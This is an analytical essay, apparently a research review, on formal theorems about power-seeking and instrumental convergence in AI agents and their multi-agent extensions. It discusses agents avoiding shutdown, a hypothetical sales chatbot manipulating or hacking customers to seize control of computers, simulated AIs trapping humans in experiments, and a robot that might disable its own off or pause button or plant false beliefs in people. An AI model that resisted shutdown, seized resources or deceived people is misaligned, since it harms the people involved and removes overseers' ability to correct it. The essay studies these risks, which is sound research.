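A more ambitious reply uses Turner and Tadepalli's conjecture that different reward settings would train different internal goals into an advanced agent. They compare this to changing a person's reward circuitry, which would presumably change the person's priorities. If they are right, different training runs would produce permuted goals, which gives the external reading some support. Thorstad answers that the conjecture goes well beyond anything they proved. Even if it is true, we still wouldn't know which reward settings designers would choose.

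Thorstad's old lady example also has a gap. A long history of upbringing and moral reflection shaped his values, and the comparison works only if training does something similar for an artificial agent. He argues that a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. That is plausible, but it is an empirical claim, and Thorstad acknowledges that the question is hard to assess in a model that represents neither value learning nor training. He seems right that counting alone can't supply a probability, but this doesn't show that the probability is low.

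### The Dreamland Problem

Both papers also present the Dreamland Problem, in which the single shutdown state at the fork is replaced by Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step but can never leave the network. If it can also stay in each state, Dreamland contains a copy of the options in either room. The same theorem that favours going right over going left then implies that entering Dreamland is optimal for most goals when compared with going left or going right.

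Thorstad sees a dilemma for defenders. If they accept the conclusion, the danger is easy to remedy by teaching agents about Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much alike and value them similarly, they give up the counting that made shutdown look unattractive. He has "considerable sympathy" for this reply.

One answer to the first half of the dilemma is to compare Dreamland with everything outside it combined, not only with each room separately. If the agent can stay in any of m dream states or n other states, and goals are spread evenly, the best state is in Dreamland for a fraction m/(m + n) of goals.

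Another possible answer to Thorstad's Dreamland example is that other agents can interfere. Nothing disturbs the agent in Dreamland, but a real computer that counts sheep needs electricity, and somebody can unplug it. If the agent is more likely to be unplugged inside Dreamland than outside, the copy is no longer exact, just as with unequal guards. An agent that wanted to dream forever might also have a reason to secure its power supply first.

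The second half of the dilemma is harder to answer. Defenders could count only goals that value all the dream states equally. Dreamland would then be no better than a single shutdown state, and most of the remaining goals would avoid it. But they would have to decide in advance which states an agent would regard as equivalent, and the theorems give no way to do this.

Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people may not preserve an agent's options, partly because it leaves fewer agents to interact with. If people produce outcomes that the agent couldn't bring about alone, such as trades or inventions, the agent's options when people can act freely may include a copy of its options when they can't. Under the theorems, leaving people free to act would then be better for most goals.

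## Does enlarging the state change which options count as many?

Dreamland looked attractive because each of its harmless states counts separately in the theorems. Adding other players' memories to the state can have a similar effect. A goal in these theorems assigns a reward to every state, so splitting one state into several according to what another player remembers adds goals whose reward depends on that memory.

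### Three parting messages

Suppose the other player in the four-state game always keeps, and the agent must send one of three messages, A, B or C, before it switches off. The other player remembers the message permanently. An agent that enters a room sends nothing. The enlarged state then has six possible values: start, room 1, room 2, off-A, off-B and off-C, where the letter is the remembered message.

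The agent now has five permanent destinations, and in three of them it is off. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, each destination is equally likely to have the highest reward, so switching off is optimal for 3/5 of goals, up from 1/3 without the messages. Counting an orbit gives the same answer, because there are 720 ways to assign six different rewards to the states, and an off-state has a higher reward than both rooms in 432 of them. The POWER of start rises from 3/4 to 5/6, the average of the largest of five draws, although the agent has gained only a choice of which message to send before it switches off.

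Theorem 6.13 now favours shutdown, because exchanging room 1 with off-A and room 2 with off-B maps the two rooms onto two of the three off-states and leaves off-C over. Corollary 6.14 still holds for each off-state separately, so staying in off-A is not the best long-run behaviour for most goals. But we can no longer conclude that avoiding shutdown is best for most goals, because that conclusion relied on shutdown being a single state.

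In their Pac-Man example, Turner and colleagues suppose that the "game over" state shows the game's final configuration, so dying in different places leads to different terminal states. This counts in favour of escaping the first ghost, because a player who survives for a while can still die in many other ways.

With k parting messages, switching off is optimal for k/(k + 2) of goals, or 99.8% when k is 1,000. But a larger memory doesn't always favour shutdown. If the agent also had to send one of three messages before entering a room, there would be nine permanent destinations, three of them off, and the share would return to 1/3. If it could instead send one message from a room whenever it liked, or stay silent forever, each room would have four permanent versions, and switching off would be optimal for 3/11 of goals.

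Goals that depend only on the physical state give off-A, off-B and off-C the same reward, so switching off is optimal for 1/3 of these goals, as it was without the messages. This doesn't contradict Theorem 6.13, which is about whole orbits. One distribution over goals draws a single reward for all three off-states and a separate reward for each of the other states. Relabelling the six states produces 20 distributions, one for each set of three states that could share a reward. In ten of them, an off-state is more likely to be optimal than a room, and in nine, the two are equally likely. A room is more likely only in the original distribution, which is also the only one whose goals all ignore the message.

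### When every history is a state

If other players can react to anything the agent has ever done, the state may have to be the whole history. Suppose their reactions are deterministic and the agent always has the same number of actions. Each action then leads to a new state that no other history can reach, so the state graph is a tree with constant branching, and the subtree beyond each state has the same shape. If rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, every state has the same POWER.

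The theorems then predict no tendency to choose one action over another. Swapping everything that follows one action with everything that follows another is a full symmetry, so every orbit contains as many goals that favour the first action as goals that favour the second.

An endless tree has infinitely many states, but the theorems apply only to finite state spaces. We can end the tree after a fixed number of steps and keep the agent in its final state forever, but then POWER is equal only among states at the same depth. With two actions and γ approaching 1, POWER is 2/3 one step before the end and 4/5 two steps before it. All the actions available in a state lead to the same depth, so the agent still has no reason to prefer one for the POWER it leads to.

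This changes if other players can end the agent's influence. Suppose the agent presses a left or right button three times, and another player remembers the sequence. Four of the eight possible sequences begin with each button, so pressing left first is optimal for 1/2 of uniform goals as γ approaches 1. If the other player instead disconnects both buttons whenever the first press is right, only one history can follow that press. Four can still follow a first press on the left, so pressing left first is optimal for 4/5 of goals. With ten presses, that fraction rises to 512/513.

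But the result depends on what the state records after the disconnection. If a device logs the buttons the agent tries to press, even though they no longer do anything, there are eight histories again and the advantage of pressing left disappears.

Turner has used a larger example to compare several ways of describing an environment. An agent sees an image of black and white pixels and flips one pixel per step for 50 steps. If its first action is to flip pixel 1, it loses control and its later actions have no effect. For an image of four pixels, the number of options the agent can distinguish depends on what its goals are about:

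| What goals can depend on | Options after losing control | Options after keeping control | Share of each orbit for which keeping control is at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final image and whether the agent still has control | 1 | 8 | At least 8/9 |
| The whole sequence of images | 1 | 4⁴⁹, or about 3 × 10²⁹ | Almost all |
| The images and the attempted actions | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹ | At least 1/2 |

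(Turner counts 16 final images in the first case and gets 16/17. But since each step flips exactly one pixel, only images with an even number of flipped pixels are possible after 50 steps.)

While the agent has control, comparing two successive images shows which pixel it flipped, so a record of the images already contains its actions. Recording the actions as well matters only after the agent loses control, when it adds a vast number of histories that differ only in actions that had no effect.

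### The salesperson chatbot

In an online discussion of the theorems, a commenter called Ofer argued that this makes POWER depend on arbitrary modelling choices. He imagined a student who writes about everything she does on a blog that nobody reads. The blog has no effect on her life, but if we include it in the state, the graph becomes a tree and the differences in POWER disappear.

Ofer then described a sales chatbot. The state is all the text that the chatbot and the customer have written. If this includes messages the chatbot writes after the customer closes the browser window, the chatbot never loses any options and POWER is the same in every state. But he thought that a sufficiently capable chatbot might still manipulate or hack the customer, gain control of resources and stop anyone from interfering.

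Turner agreed about POWER but didn't see a problem. An optimal policy is already as capable as possible, and in a model that contains only text, no string of messages gives the chatbot more options than any other. He thought Ofer had moved from this model to one of the wider world, where people can switch the chatbot off and resources affect what it can do. If the model includes those possibilities, the branching is no longer constant, and POWER changes as a result.

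Ofer replied that he meant the wider world. In his version, the state gives the position of every atom in an Earth-like environment, where the chatbot's text simply appears at each step. The physics is complex enough that every sequence of messages leaves a different arrangement of atoms, so the graph is a tree even though the world contains people and computers. If the chatbot's goal is to maximise what the customer pays, it might still do best by taking over the world's computers.

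Turner replied that it might for that goal, but that instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals. People in Ofer's world might shut down a process that the chatbot had started, but nothing can stop the chatbot from writing any text it could have written otherwise. The environment therefore has the same structure as one where the agent fills a numbered list with strings, and nobody would expect most goals over such lists to favour world domination.

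This seems right about the theorems, but it leaves open why we should count all those goals equally. Ofer wanted to weight goals by how likely we are to meet an AI that pursues them, which would favour simple ones. He also pointed out that we can add a log of the agent's actions to any environment. It would be strange if a log that affects nothing could make a dangerous agent safe.

The two also disagreed about whether such a log is realistic. Ofer compared it to a security camera's recording, but Turner objected that the camera would stop recording the agent's choices once the agent was destroyed, whereas the log would keep recording them. Ofer suggested a robot shut in a box, able to move but not to affect anything outside. Its movements would leave traces in the box, so no two histories would lead to the same state, but for practical purposes the robot would be as powerless as if it had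 been switched off.

Turner's more general reply was that the modeller can't choose any state graph they like. Designers decide what information an agent receives and what actions it can take. If what the agent sees next depends only on what it sees now and what it does, those decisions and the dynamics of the environment determine the MDP. Turner accepts that most goals in Pac-Man would favour dying immediately if the "game over" state were really an enormous number of different states. But he says that it isn't, and that we can check this by looking at how the agent encodes the game.

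Adam Shimi agreed with Turner's conclusion but objected that designers still have to choose the encoding. A designer could use just three states for Pac-Man, one each for the starting position, death by ghost, and survival. Survival would then have no advantage over death in the count. Shimi thought that this model was too crude to produce good play and that Ofer's was needlessly complicated, so the trade-off between simplicity and performance would rule out both. He expected reasonable models between these extremes to give mostly similar results.

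Turner accepted that there is no uniquely correct encoding. To predict what future agents will do, he would consider the encodings designers might use and the goals they might specify with each one. He thought it plausible that the choice of encoding would make little difference in practice, but he didn't claim to have shown this.

The parting messages are a reason to doubt this last point, since an agent that could read the other player's memory would face a different count from one that couldn't. They also show a limit to Turner's more general reply, which assumes that the agent's observations already form an MDP. Other players may remember things the agent can't see, and then we have to enlarge the state to predict what they will do, whatever the designers chose to encode. Needing the added information for prediction doesn't settle whether the agent's goals should depend on it.

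### Counting visits to physical states

The state in an MDP has two jobs: it predicts what happens next, and it determines the reward. One possible repair is to use the enlarged state for prediction but let rewards depend only on the physical state. Let f(s, m) be the discounted time that the agent spends in physical state s while the other players' memory is m. The total time in s is

g(s) = Σ f(s, m), summed over the possible memories m.

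If the reward r depends only on s, the value of the policy is

Σ f(s, m) · r(s), summed over s and m, = Σ g(s) · r(s), summed over s.

So for these goals, two policies with the same totals have the same value, regardless of what any agent remembers. We can then apply the swap argument to a menu of totals instead of a menu of visit distributions. The lemmas behind the theorems allow this under the same conditions as before: the menu must be the same for every goal, and the larger set of totals must contain a copy of the smaller one. Turner and Tadepalli's more general result also applies, with the rewards for physical states as the settings that the swap permutes.

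In the parting-message example, all three ways of switching off have the same total, so they become one option. The agent can end up switched off, in room 1 or in room 2, and staying on is again optimal for 2/3 of goals.

We could have got the same answer by merging the three off-states, because the message affects nothing that happens later. The repair is more useful when earlier actions do affect what happens later. Suppose an agent entering a room may greet the other player, who then always keeps. If the agent doesn't greet, the player always switches. We can't leave the greeting out of the state, since the agent's next room depends on it. An agent that greets can spend all its remaining time in the room it prefers, which is always at least as good as dividing that time between the rooms, as it would without greeting. Staying on is therefore optimal for 2/3 of goals about physical states.

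If goals could also depend on whether the agent had greeted the player, there would be four room states. As γ approaches 1, an agent that stays on could greet the player and settle in either room, or alternate between the rooms without greeting the player. Alternating could now be the best choice, because the agent might value being in the rooms without having greeted the player. Switching off would be optimal for 13/48 of uniform goals, or about 27%, rather than 1/3.

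A symmetry of the enlarged state carries over to the totals if it moves all versions of a physical state together. In the greeting example, exchanging room 1 with room 2 does this as long as we leave the memory of the greeting unchanged. In the parting-message example, exchanging room 1 with off-A doesn't, because it leaves off-B and off-C in place. That exchange also turns some goals about physical states into goals about messages, so the partner goal that the swap argument needs may not be among the goals we are counting.

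Totals can also show symmetries that are hidden in the enlarged state. If the other player always keeps but counts the days the agent spends in room 1, that room becomes an endless series of states, one for each day, while room 2 remains a single state. No relabelling can match the two options, but their totals match exactly. Each item on the menu of totals has one entry per physical state, even when the memory has infinitely many possible values, as it can with players who learn. The menu may still contain infinitely many items, and then only the basic inequality carries over directly.

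The same idea applies to the salesperson. Suppose the chatbot's goals depend only on whether the customer finally buys nothing, a basic plan or a premium plan. If the chatbot opens rudely, the customer leaves and buys nothing. If it opens politely, it can bring about any of the three results. A polite opening is strictly better for 2/3 of uniform goals and equally good for the rest, even if the chatbot can keep writing after the customer has gone. The argument would extend to hacking the customer if hacking gave the chatbot control over more results than an ordinary sale, but we would have to show separately that it does.

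### Which goals should count?

Turner accepted a version of this repair. He agreed that adding an action log does not change how often the original goals, which ignore the log, favour avoiding shutdown. The tendency to avoid shutdown disappears only if we spread goals evenly over every combination of world and log. He also expected the goals people would actually give an agent to have enough structure for the tendency to persist.

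But the repair depends on what we count as a physical state. Other people's memories are physical too, whether in notebooks or brains. If the state includes the position of every atom and the laws of physics are deterministic and reversible, two different histories can't lead to the same state. Ignoring memories while keeping the atoms would therefore give us back Ofer's tree. The repair works only if we describe the state more coarsely, such as by which room the agent is in.

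With too coarse a description, the advantage of staying on disappears. In the four-state game with the player who always keeps, the results are:

| What the agent's goals can distinguish | Share of goals for which switching off is optimal |
|---|---|
| Only whether the agent is on or off | 1/2 |
| Off, room 1 and room 2 | 1/3 |
| The rooms and the three parting messages | 3/5 |

Leaving out everything that other people remember would also exclude many goals that designers might want. A company might reward a chatbot for leaving customers satisfied, or an assistant for keeping its user's trust. For such goals, we could keep the parts of people's memories that matter to the agent and add up visits over the rest, but we would need to know something about the agent's goals before counting them.

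Turner later argued that designers usually base rewards on a few features, such as points in a game or touchdowns in football. He found that this restriction can make the tendency stronger or weaker. In one example, the agent can settle in two places on the left or three on the right. If each place has its own reward, the theorems guarantee only that going right is at least as good as going left for half of each orbit. If rewards depend only on the shape marked on the floor, with one shape on the left and two others on the right, the guarantee rises to two thirds.

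Ofer's proposal to favour simple goals would avoid drawing a sharp line, but it weakens the swap argument. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the original theorems, at first suggested that the argument would survive because a swapped goal is only slightly more complex than the original. Another commenter objected that describing the right swap may require describing much of the environment, and Shah withdrew his claim. Under a standard simplicity weighting, every extra bit halves a goal's weight, so if the swap takes 100 bits to describe, the argument guarantees the swapped goal only about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the original goal's weight. Simple goals may still favour keeping control, but the swap argument can't prove it.

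## What have attempts to measure POWER among several agents found?

Single-agent POWER leaves out what other agents lose, however we count goals. To study those losses, we need to define POWER for every player in a game. Each player's POWER then depends on how the others behave, and researchers have made quite different assumptions about that behavior.

### Holding everyone's strategy fixed

Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a 2021 post from a project that Turner mentored, uses Bayesian games. In these games, each player privately learns its type, which can determine its reward function, and then all the players act once, at the same time. A strategy specifies how a player acts for each type it might have, and a strategy profile σ lists everyone's strategies. If σ_−i stands for the strategies of everyone except player i, then

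POWER(i, σ) = E[max over a_i of f_i(t_i, a_i, σ_−i)],

where E averages over the player's possible types t_i, and f_i is its expected reward from action a_i. This is the average value of a best response, so the player's own strategy doesn't affect its POWER.

The main theorem is about constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number c. In these games, the players' POWER adds up to at least c, with equality exactly when σ is a Nash equilibrium. To prove this, let U_i(σ) be the average reward that player i actually gets. A best response does at least as well as the player's current strategy, so

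Σ POWER(i, σ) ≥ Σ U_i(σ) = c, summed over the players.

Total POWER equals c only if the players are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. Otherwise, it exceeds c by the sum of what each player could gain that way. In a chess game between two beginners, for example, either player could win by playing perfectly against the other's mistakes, so both have the power to win even though they can't both win.

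The same effect appears in the four-state game if we treat it as a single round. The agent chooses a destination, the other player chooses how to act in the rooms, and both care only about long-run averages. The agent's rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, as before. The other player knows these rewards and receives 1 minus the agent's reward, so c = 1.

| Agent's strategy | Other player's strategy | Agent's POWER | Other player's POWER | Total |
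|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the best of the three destinations | Always keeps | 3/4 | 1/2 | 5/4 |
| Picks the best of the three destinations | Moves the agent to the worse room | 7/12 | 1/2 | 13/12 |
| Stays on only if the worse room beats off | Moves the agent to the worse room | 7/12 | 5/12 | 1 |

In the first row, the other player gets only 1/4 on average, but it could get 1/2 by moving the agent to the worse room. When it starts doing so, its own POWER stays the same and the agent's falls. When the agent then takes this interference into account, only the other player's POWER falls. Stavrianos explains the general pattern in the same way, saying that as a player's strategy improves, other players lose the chance to profit from its mistakes.

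This is only a tendency. In matching pennies between two ordinary players, suppose the player who wins when the coins match mixes evenly between heads and tails, and the other always shows heads. The matcher's POWER is then 1 and the other player's is 0. If the matcher switches to its best response, which is to show heads every time, its POWER stays at 1. The other player's POWER rises to 1, because tails would now always win, so total POWER rises from 1 to 2.

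Players can also react to one another's goals under a fixed strategy profile, because a strategy maps types to actions. In a two-player constant-sum game where each player's reward function depends only on its own type, each player can work out the other's reward function from its own. In the last two rows of the table, the other player is goal-aware, so we can't apply the single-agent theorems to the agent's POWER.

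### Was the result obvious?

Adam Shimi said that neither the definition nor the theorem gave him any new insight, since playing better in a zero-sum game leaves the others less room to get what they want. Turner replied that he had at first disbelieved the theorem, because he expected total POWER to be constant whatever the players did. He had also tried defining a player's power as what it could enforce against everyone else's best efforts, before settling on a definition that uses a fixed strategy profile. He was excited that he could prove, using a measure analogous to the single-agent one, that when goals conflict, one person's gain in power eventually means less power for others.

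After rereading the post, Shimi was a little more enthusiastic. As he understood it, Turner had at first expected POWER to behave like the chance of winning, but it measures how well a player could do if everyone else's strategy stayed the same. Shimi pointed out, however, that unlike Turner's earlier idea, the new definition requires us to find out what the other players will actually do.

Shimi seems right that the proof uses little more than the definition of equilibrium. The measure would be more useful if it helped us understand games where players' goals only partly conflict. Stavrianos suspects that if all players have identical rewards, total POWER equals the sum of what each could achieve in the best case. This can't hold for every strategy profile, or even for every equilibrium. In Garrido-Merchán's game with shared payoffs of 10, 6 and 4, the players may settle on the outcome worth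 4. Each then has POWER 4, because a player who changed action alone would earn nothing, but the best case is 10.

Stavrianos later looked for a number that would place any game between these extremes. One candidate is the highest total reward the players can achieve together minus the sum of the highest rewards each could get individually. It is 0 when the players' rewards are identical. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player could earn 3 by defecting against a cooperator, but they can't both do that at once, and the most they can earn together is 4. The number is therefore 4 − (3 + 3) = −2. He didn't manage to connect this number to POWER, and he warned that a single implausible but hugely valuable outcome could change it drastically.

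Stavrianos and Turner also planned to extend POWER to Bayesian games with many steps, which would bring it closer to the MDPs of the original theorems. That extension doesn't seem to have appeared. The copy of Stavrianos's post on Turner's website still lists it as a plan. That copy also includes a later note with a warning that treating reward functions as goals is a misconception about how AI training works.

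### A human who learned alone

A game with many steps may have several equilibria that give the players different values, so "POWER at equilibrium" may not be a single number. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022; the second name is Simon Suo's username) avoid this problem in the experiments they describe in their post *Instrumental convergence* by having the players learn in turn. They reason that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that people's behavior would seem fixed to it.

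The researchers draw a goal for a simulated human and a goal for a simulated AI from a joint distribution. They first train the human while the AI acts at random, which represents the time before anyone has built the AI, when its parts are still part of nature. They then freeze the human's policy and train the AI to respond optimally to it. After repeating this for many pairs of goals, they calculate POWER for both. The AI's POWER is its average optimal value, normalised in the usual way. The human's POWER is the average value of its frozen policy when the AI follows its trained policy.

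The human's POWER figure therefore doesn't measure the best it could do, whereas under Turner's or Stavrianos's definition it would. Some of the human's loss may come from its inability to adapt rather than from a lack of options.

In the smallest experiment, a human agent and an AI agent move around a 3×3 grid and can share a cell, which gives 9 × 9 = 81 joint states. Each agent's goal assigns every joint state a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If the two goals are identical, the agents have the same POWER in every state, because they receive the same rewards at the same times. In this case, the human benefits even more from the AI's freedom of movement than from its own. The human's POWER is 0.9206 when it is in a corner and the AI is in the centre, but 0.9139 when they swap places.

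If the goals are independent, the human's POWER is highest when the human is in the centre and the AI is in a corner, and it falls as the AI's options grow. The AI's POWER is also highest when the AI is in the centre, but the human's position hardly affects it, apparently because the AI can exploit the human's frozen policy almost perfectly. Across the 81 states, the correlation between the two agents' POWER is about −0.5. The researchers call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default" because the agents value opposite positions even though their goals are unrelated.

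They also tried intermediate cases, where the goals were identical with some probability and independent otherwise. The correlation in POWER stayed negative until that probability reached about 0.2. They caution that correlation between goals is a poor measure of alignment in the real world, because two goals could be highly correlated overall even if the AI's favourite outcomes were the human's worst.

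The agents in this grid can't block or push each other. The AI's position matters to the human only because the goals are defined over joint states (the positions of both agents), so the reward for each of the human's cells changes when the AI moves. If each agent's goal depended only on its own cell, neither agent's position would affect the other's POWER, and the correlation would be exactly zero because the 81 states pair every position of the human with every position of the AI. People do care what the machines around them are doing, but the goals here assume they care about that as much as about their own position, which is a strong assumption.

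### Why unrelated goals can still conflict

In the four-state game, the AI's options can reduce the human's POWER even if neither player has such preferences. Here the AI is the agent that chooses at the start, and the human is the player who keeps or switches. A human who learns alone will move the AI to whichever room the human prefers. Suppose the goals are independent and γ approaches 1. If the AI had to enter a room, its POWER at the start would be 1/2 and the human's would be 2/3. The option to choose off raises the AI's POWER to 2/3 but lowers the human's to 7/12, because the AI avoids the human's favourite room half the time. If the goals are identical, the same option raises both from 2/3 to 3/4.

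The correlation across states is a less reliable guide. In the off state, both players have POWER 1/2, and in either room, the AI has 1/2 and the human 2/3. With the figures for the start included, the correlation is about −0.17. If we add two more permanent states that nobody can reach from the start, it becomes about +0.08, even though nothing changes for either player in the original four states. The correlation weights every state equally, however rarely the players visit it, so even its sign can depend on how we divide the world into states.

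### Do the original theorems cover the frozen human?

If the goals are independent, each fixed human policy gives the AI an ordinary induced MDP that doesn't depend on the AI's goal. The theorems then apply to the AI wherever its options contain the required copies. Exact copies may be rare, since a human who heads for a favourite cell breaks the grid's symmetries. The theorems don't apply to the human's POWER, because the human's policy isn't a best response to the AI.

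If the goals are correlated, the human has learned its policy for a goal related to the AI's, so changing the AI's goal also changes which frozen policies the AI is likely to face. This makes the human a goal-aware player, even though it learned its policy without knowing that the AI would exist.

In the four-state game, the frozen human behaves exactly like the ally if its goals are identical to the AI's, and like the adversary if they are opposite. Staying on is optimal for 2/3 of the AI's goals in the first case and 1/3 in the second. If the goals are identical with probability β and independent otherwise, the share is 1/2 + β/6. If the human's policy were frozen and only the AI's goals were shuffled, the share would always be 1/2.

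Shuffling both players' goals together would keep the relation between them intact, but it could repair the swap argument only if the relabelling were a symmetry of the game, because otherwise the human's policy wouldn't follow it. Comparing staying on with switching off requires exchanging the off state with a room, which isn't a symmetry of the four-state game.

### Blocking the corridor

Harris and simonsdsuo repeated the experiment with independent goals in a maze of 31 cells, which has 31 × 31 = 961 joint states. They then added a physical interaction by forbidding the agents to share a cell, which leaves 930 states. The correlations between the agents' POWER were:

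| Discount rate | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Barring the agents from sharing a cell made the correlation between their POWER less negative when they were short-sighted and more negative when they were far-sighted. Short-sighted agents that are next to each other block each other's moves, so both have less POWER. Their shared interest in keeping apart partly offsets the conflict between them. In one state, for example, the AI is in a corridor beside the human, and in another it is at a junction farther away. If they can share a cell, the human has more POWER in the first state (0.680 against 0.653) because the AI has fewer options there. If they can't, the human has less POWER in the first state (0.640 against 0.651) because the AI blocks its path.

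With a discount rate of 0.99, the AI has the most POWER where it can trap the human in a dead-end corridor. Trapping the human presumably helps an AI with unrelated goals because its rewards also depend on where the human is, and confinement gives it more control over which joint states occur. Signs of this strategy appeared fairly abruptly as the discount rate rose above 0.9, which surprised the researchers.

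Harris describes the series' results as direct experimental evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis. They do seem to be evidence that the effect can occur, but not of how common it is. The researchers call their conclusions anecdotal and say they are far from a systematic study. They used only uniform rewards, although real rewards may be much sparser. They also always had the AI act at random while the human learned. In early tests, a deterministic AI at that stage tended to leave the human more vulnerable later.

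They also accept that their set-up suits the limiting case where an AI learns far faster than people, not the period before that. When a reader asked how the definition would apply to chess, the answer was that it could only describe a human playing a superintelligent AI, not two evenly matched players. Another reader wondered whether two agents with identical goals might still compete to survive if neither could be sure what the other was thinking. The experiments can't test this, because the AI knows the human's policy perfectly and the human never considers the AI.

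### How much harm could one step do?

Other measures don't follow Turner's definition. A companion post, *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT*, proposes a measure of how much a player affects some numerical outcome of a game, but describes the work as unreviewed. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, say that extending the single-agent measures to several agents is promising, but they use a measure that is easier to train with instead.

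One attempt measures the power that one player has over another, with every player's policy and reward function fixed. The power of player j over player i in a given state is how much i's expected return would fall if j took the worst possible action for i in that one step and then went back to its usual policy. Unlike POWER, this measure does not average over goals.

The result can be counterintuitive. In the four-state game, suppose the other player always keeps and the agent is in the room it prefers. A single hostile switch would leave the agent in the worse room permanently, lowering its long-run average reward by 1/3, averaged over uniformly distributed goals. If the other player tosses a coin at every step, one hostile step makes no long-run difference. The adversary also has no power over the agent by this measure, because it is already doing its worst. Li and Dennis accept such results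 because they define power as the difference a player could make, not the harm it is already causing.

Li and Dennis use the measure to train teams that don't depend too heavily on any one member. In one example, two players earn 3 each by cooperating, but either can reduce the other's reward to 0. A player who defends instead is sure of 2. If the training objective subtracts λ times the other player's power, cooperating is worth 3 − 3λ, so defending is better once λ is above 1/3. Li and Dennis prove that every finite Markov game has an equilibrium for this kind of objective, whatever the value of λ. Their proof converts the game into one where an adversary occasionally takes over a player for a single step.

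### Planning around human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, design an objective for a robot that should increase people's power instead of its own. The robot doesn't try to learn what people want. It considers many goals that a person might have, each of which is an event that either happens or doesn't, and estimates the probability V that the person could bring each one about. The person's power, in bits, is

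W = log₂ Σ V^ζ, summed over the possible goals,

where ζ is a number above 1 that favours reliability. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit. With ζ = 2, someone who can choose between two coin tosses, each with two outcomes that the other toss can't produce, has log₂(4 · 1/4) = 0 bits.

To estimate V, the robot needs a model of how people behave. It assumes that each person has fixed beliefs about what other people will do, perhaps based on social norms, and that these beliefs may be wrong. Each person acts partly from habit and partly by choosing better actions more often than worse ones. The robot also assumes that people expect it to take the worst action for them that it hasn't publicly ruled out. Heitzig and Potham make this last assumption because it gives the robot a reason to make binding promises, which increase what people can plan for, whatever their goals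 are. They don't claim that people think this way.

The robot works out the human policies before choosing its own, much as in Harris's experiments. This order avoids having to choose among equilibria. But the human in those experiments learned as if the AI were random noise, while the people in this model plan for the worst case. The robot then estimates what people can actually achieve using its own policy and its own predictions of how others will behave, not the people's possibly mistaken beliefs.

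In the four-state game, suppose the human's possible goals are for the robot to end up off, in room 1 or in room 2. Once the robot enters a room, a fully rational human can achieve either of the two room goals, so W is 1 bit. If the robot switches itself off, W is 0. The robot stays on only because this leaves the human with a choice.

More options don't always mean more power in this model, because people make mistakes. Suppose the robot can offer k actions, each of which achieves a different goal, and the person picks the right one with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where β measures how rational the person is. Then k times this probability to the power ζ is highest at

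k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the robot would offer about 19 options, however many more it had available.

Heitzig and Potham tested a robot with this objective in a small grid where a locked door separated a human from a goal that the robot didn't know about. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The objective can therefore produce helpful behaviour with one human in a simple world, but the researchers say it still needs tests in large, safety-critical environments and thorough independent attempts to find its flaws.

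Heitzig and Potham's own analysis shows some possible problems. A robot that considers itself very useful to people might disable a button that would destroy it, or even one that would pause it. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs helped them achieve more of their possible goals. To address the second problem, Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the robot for any gap between what people expect others to do and what those others are likely to do.
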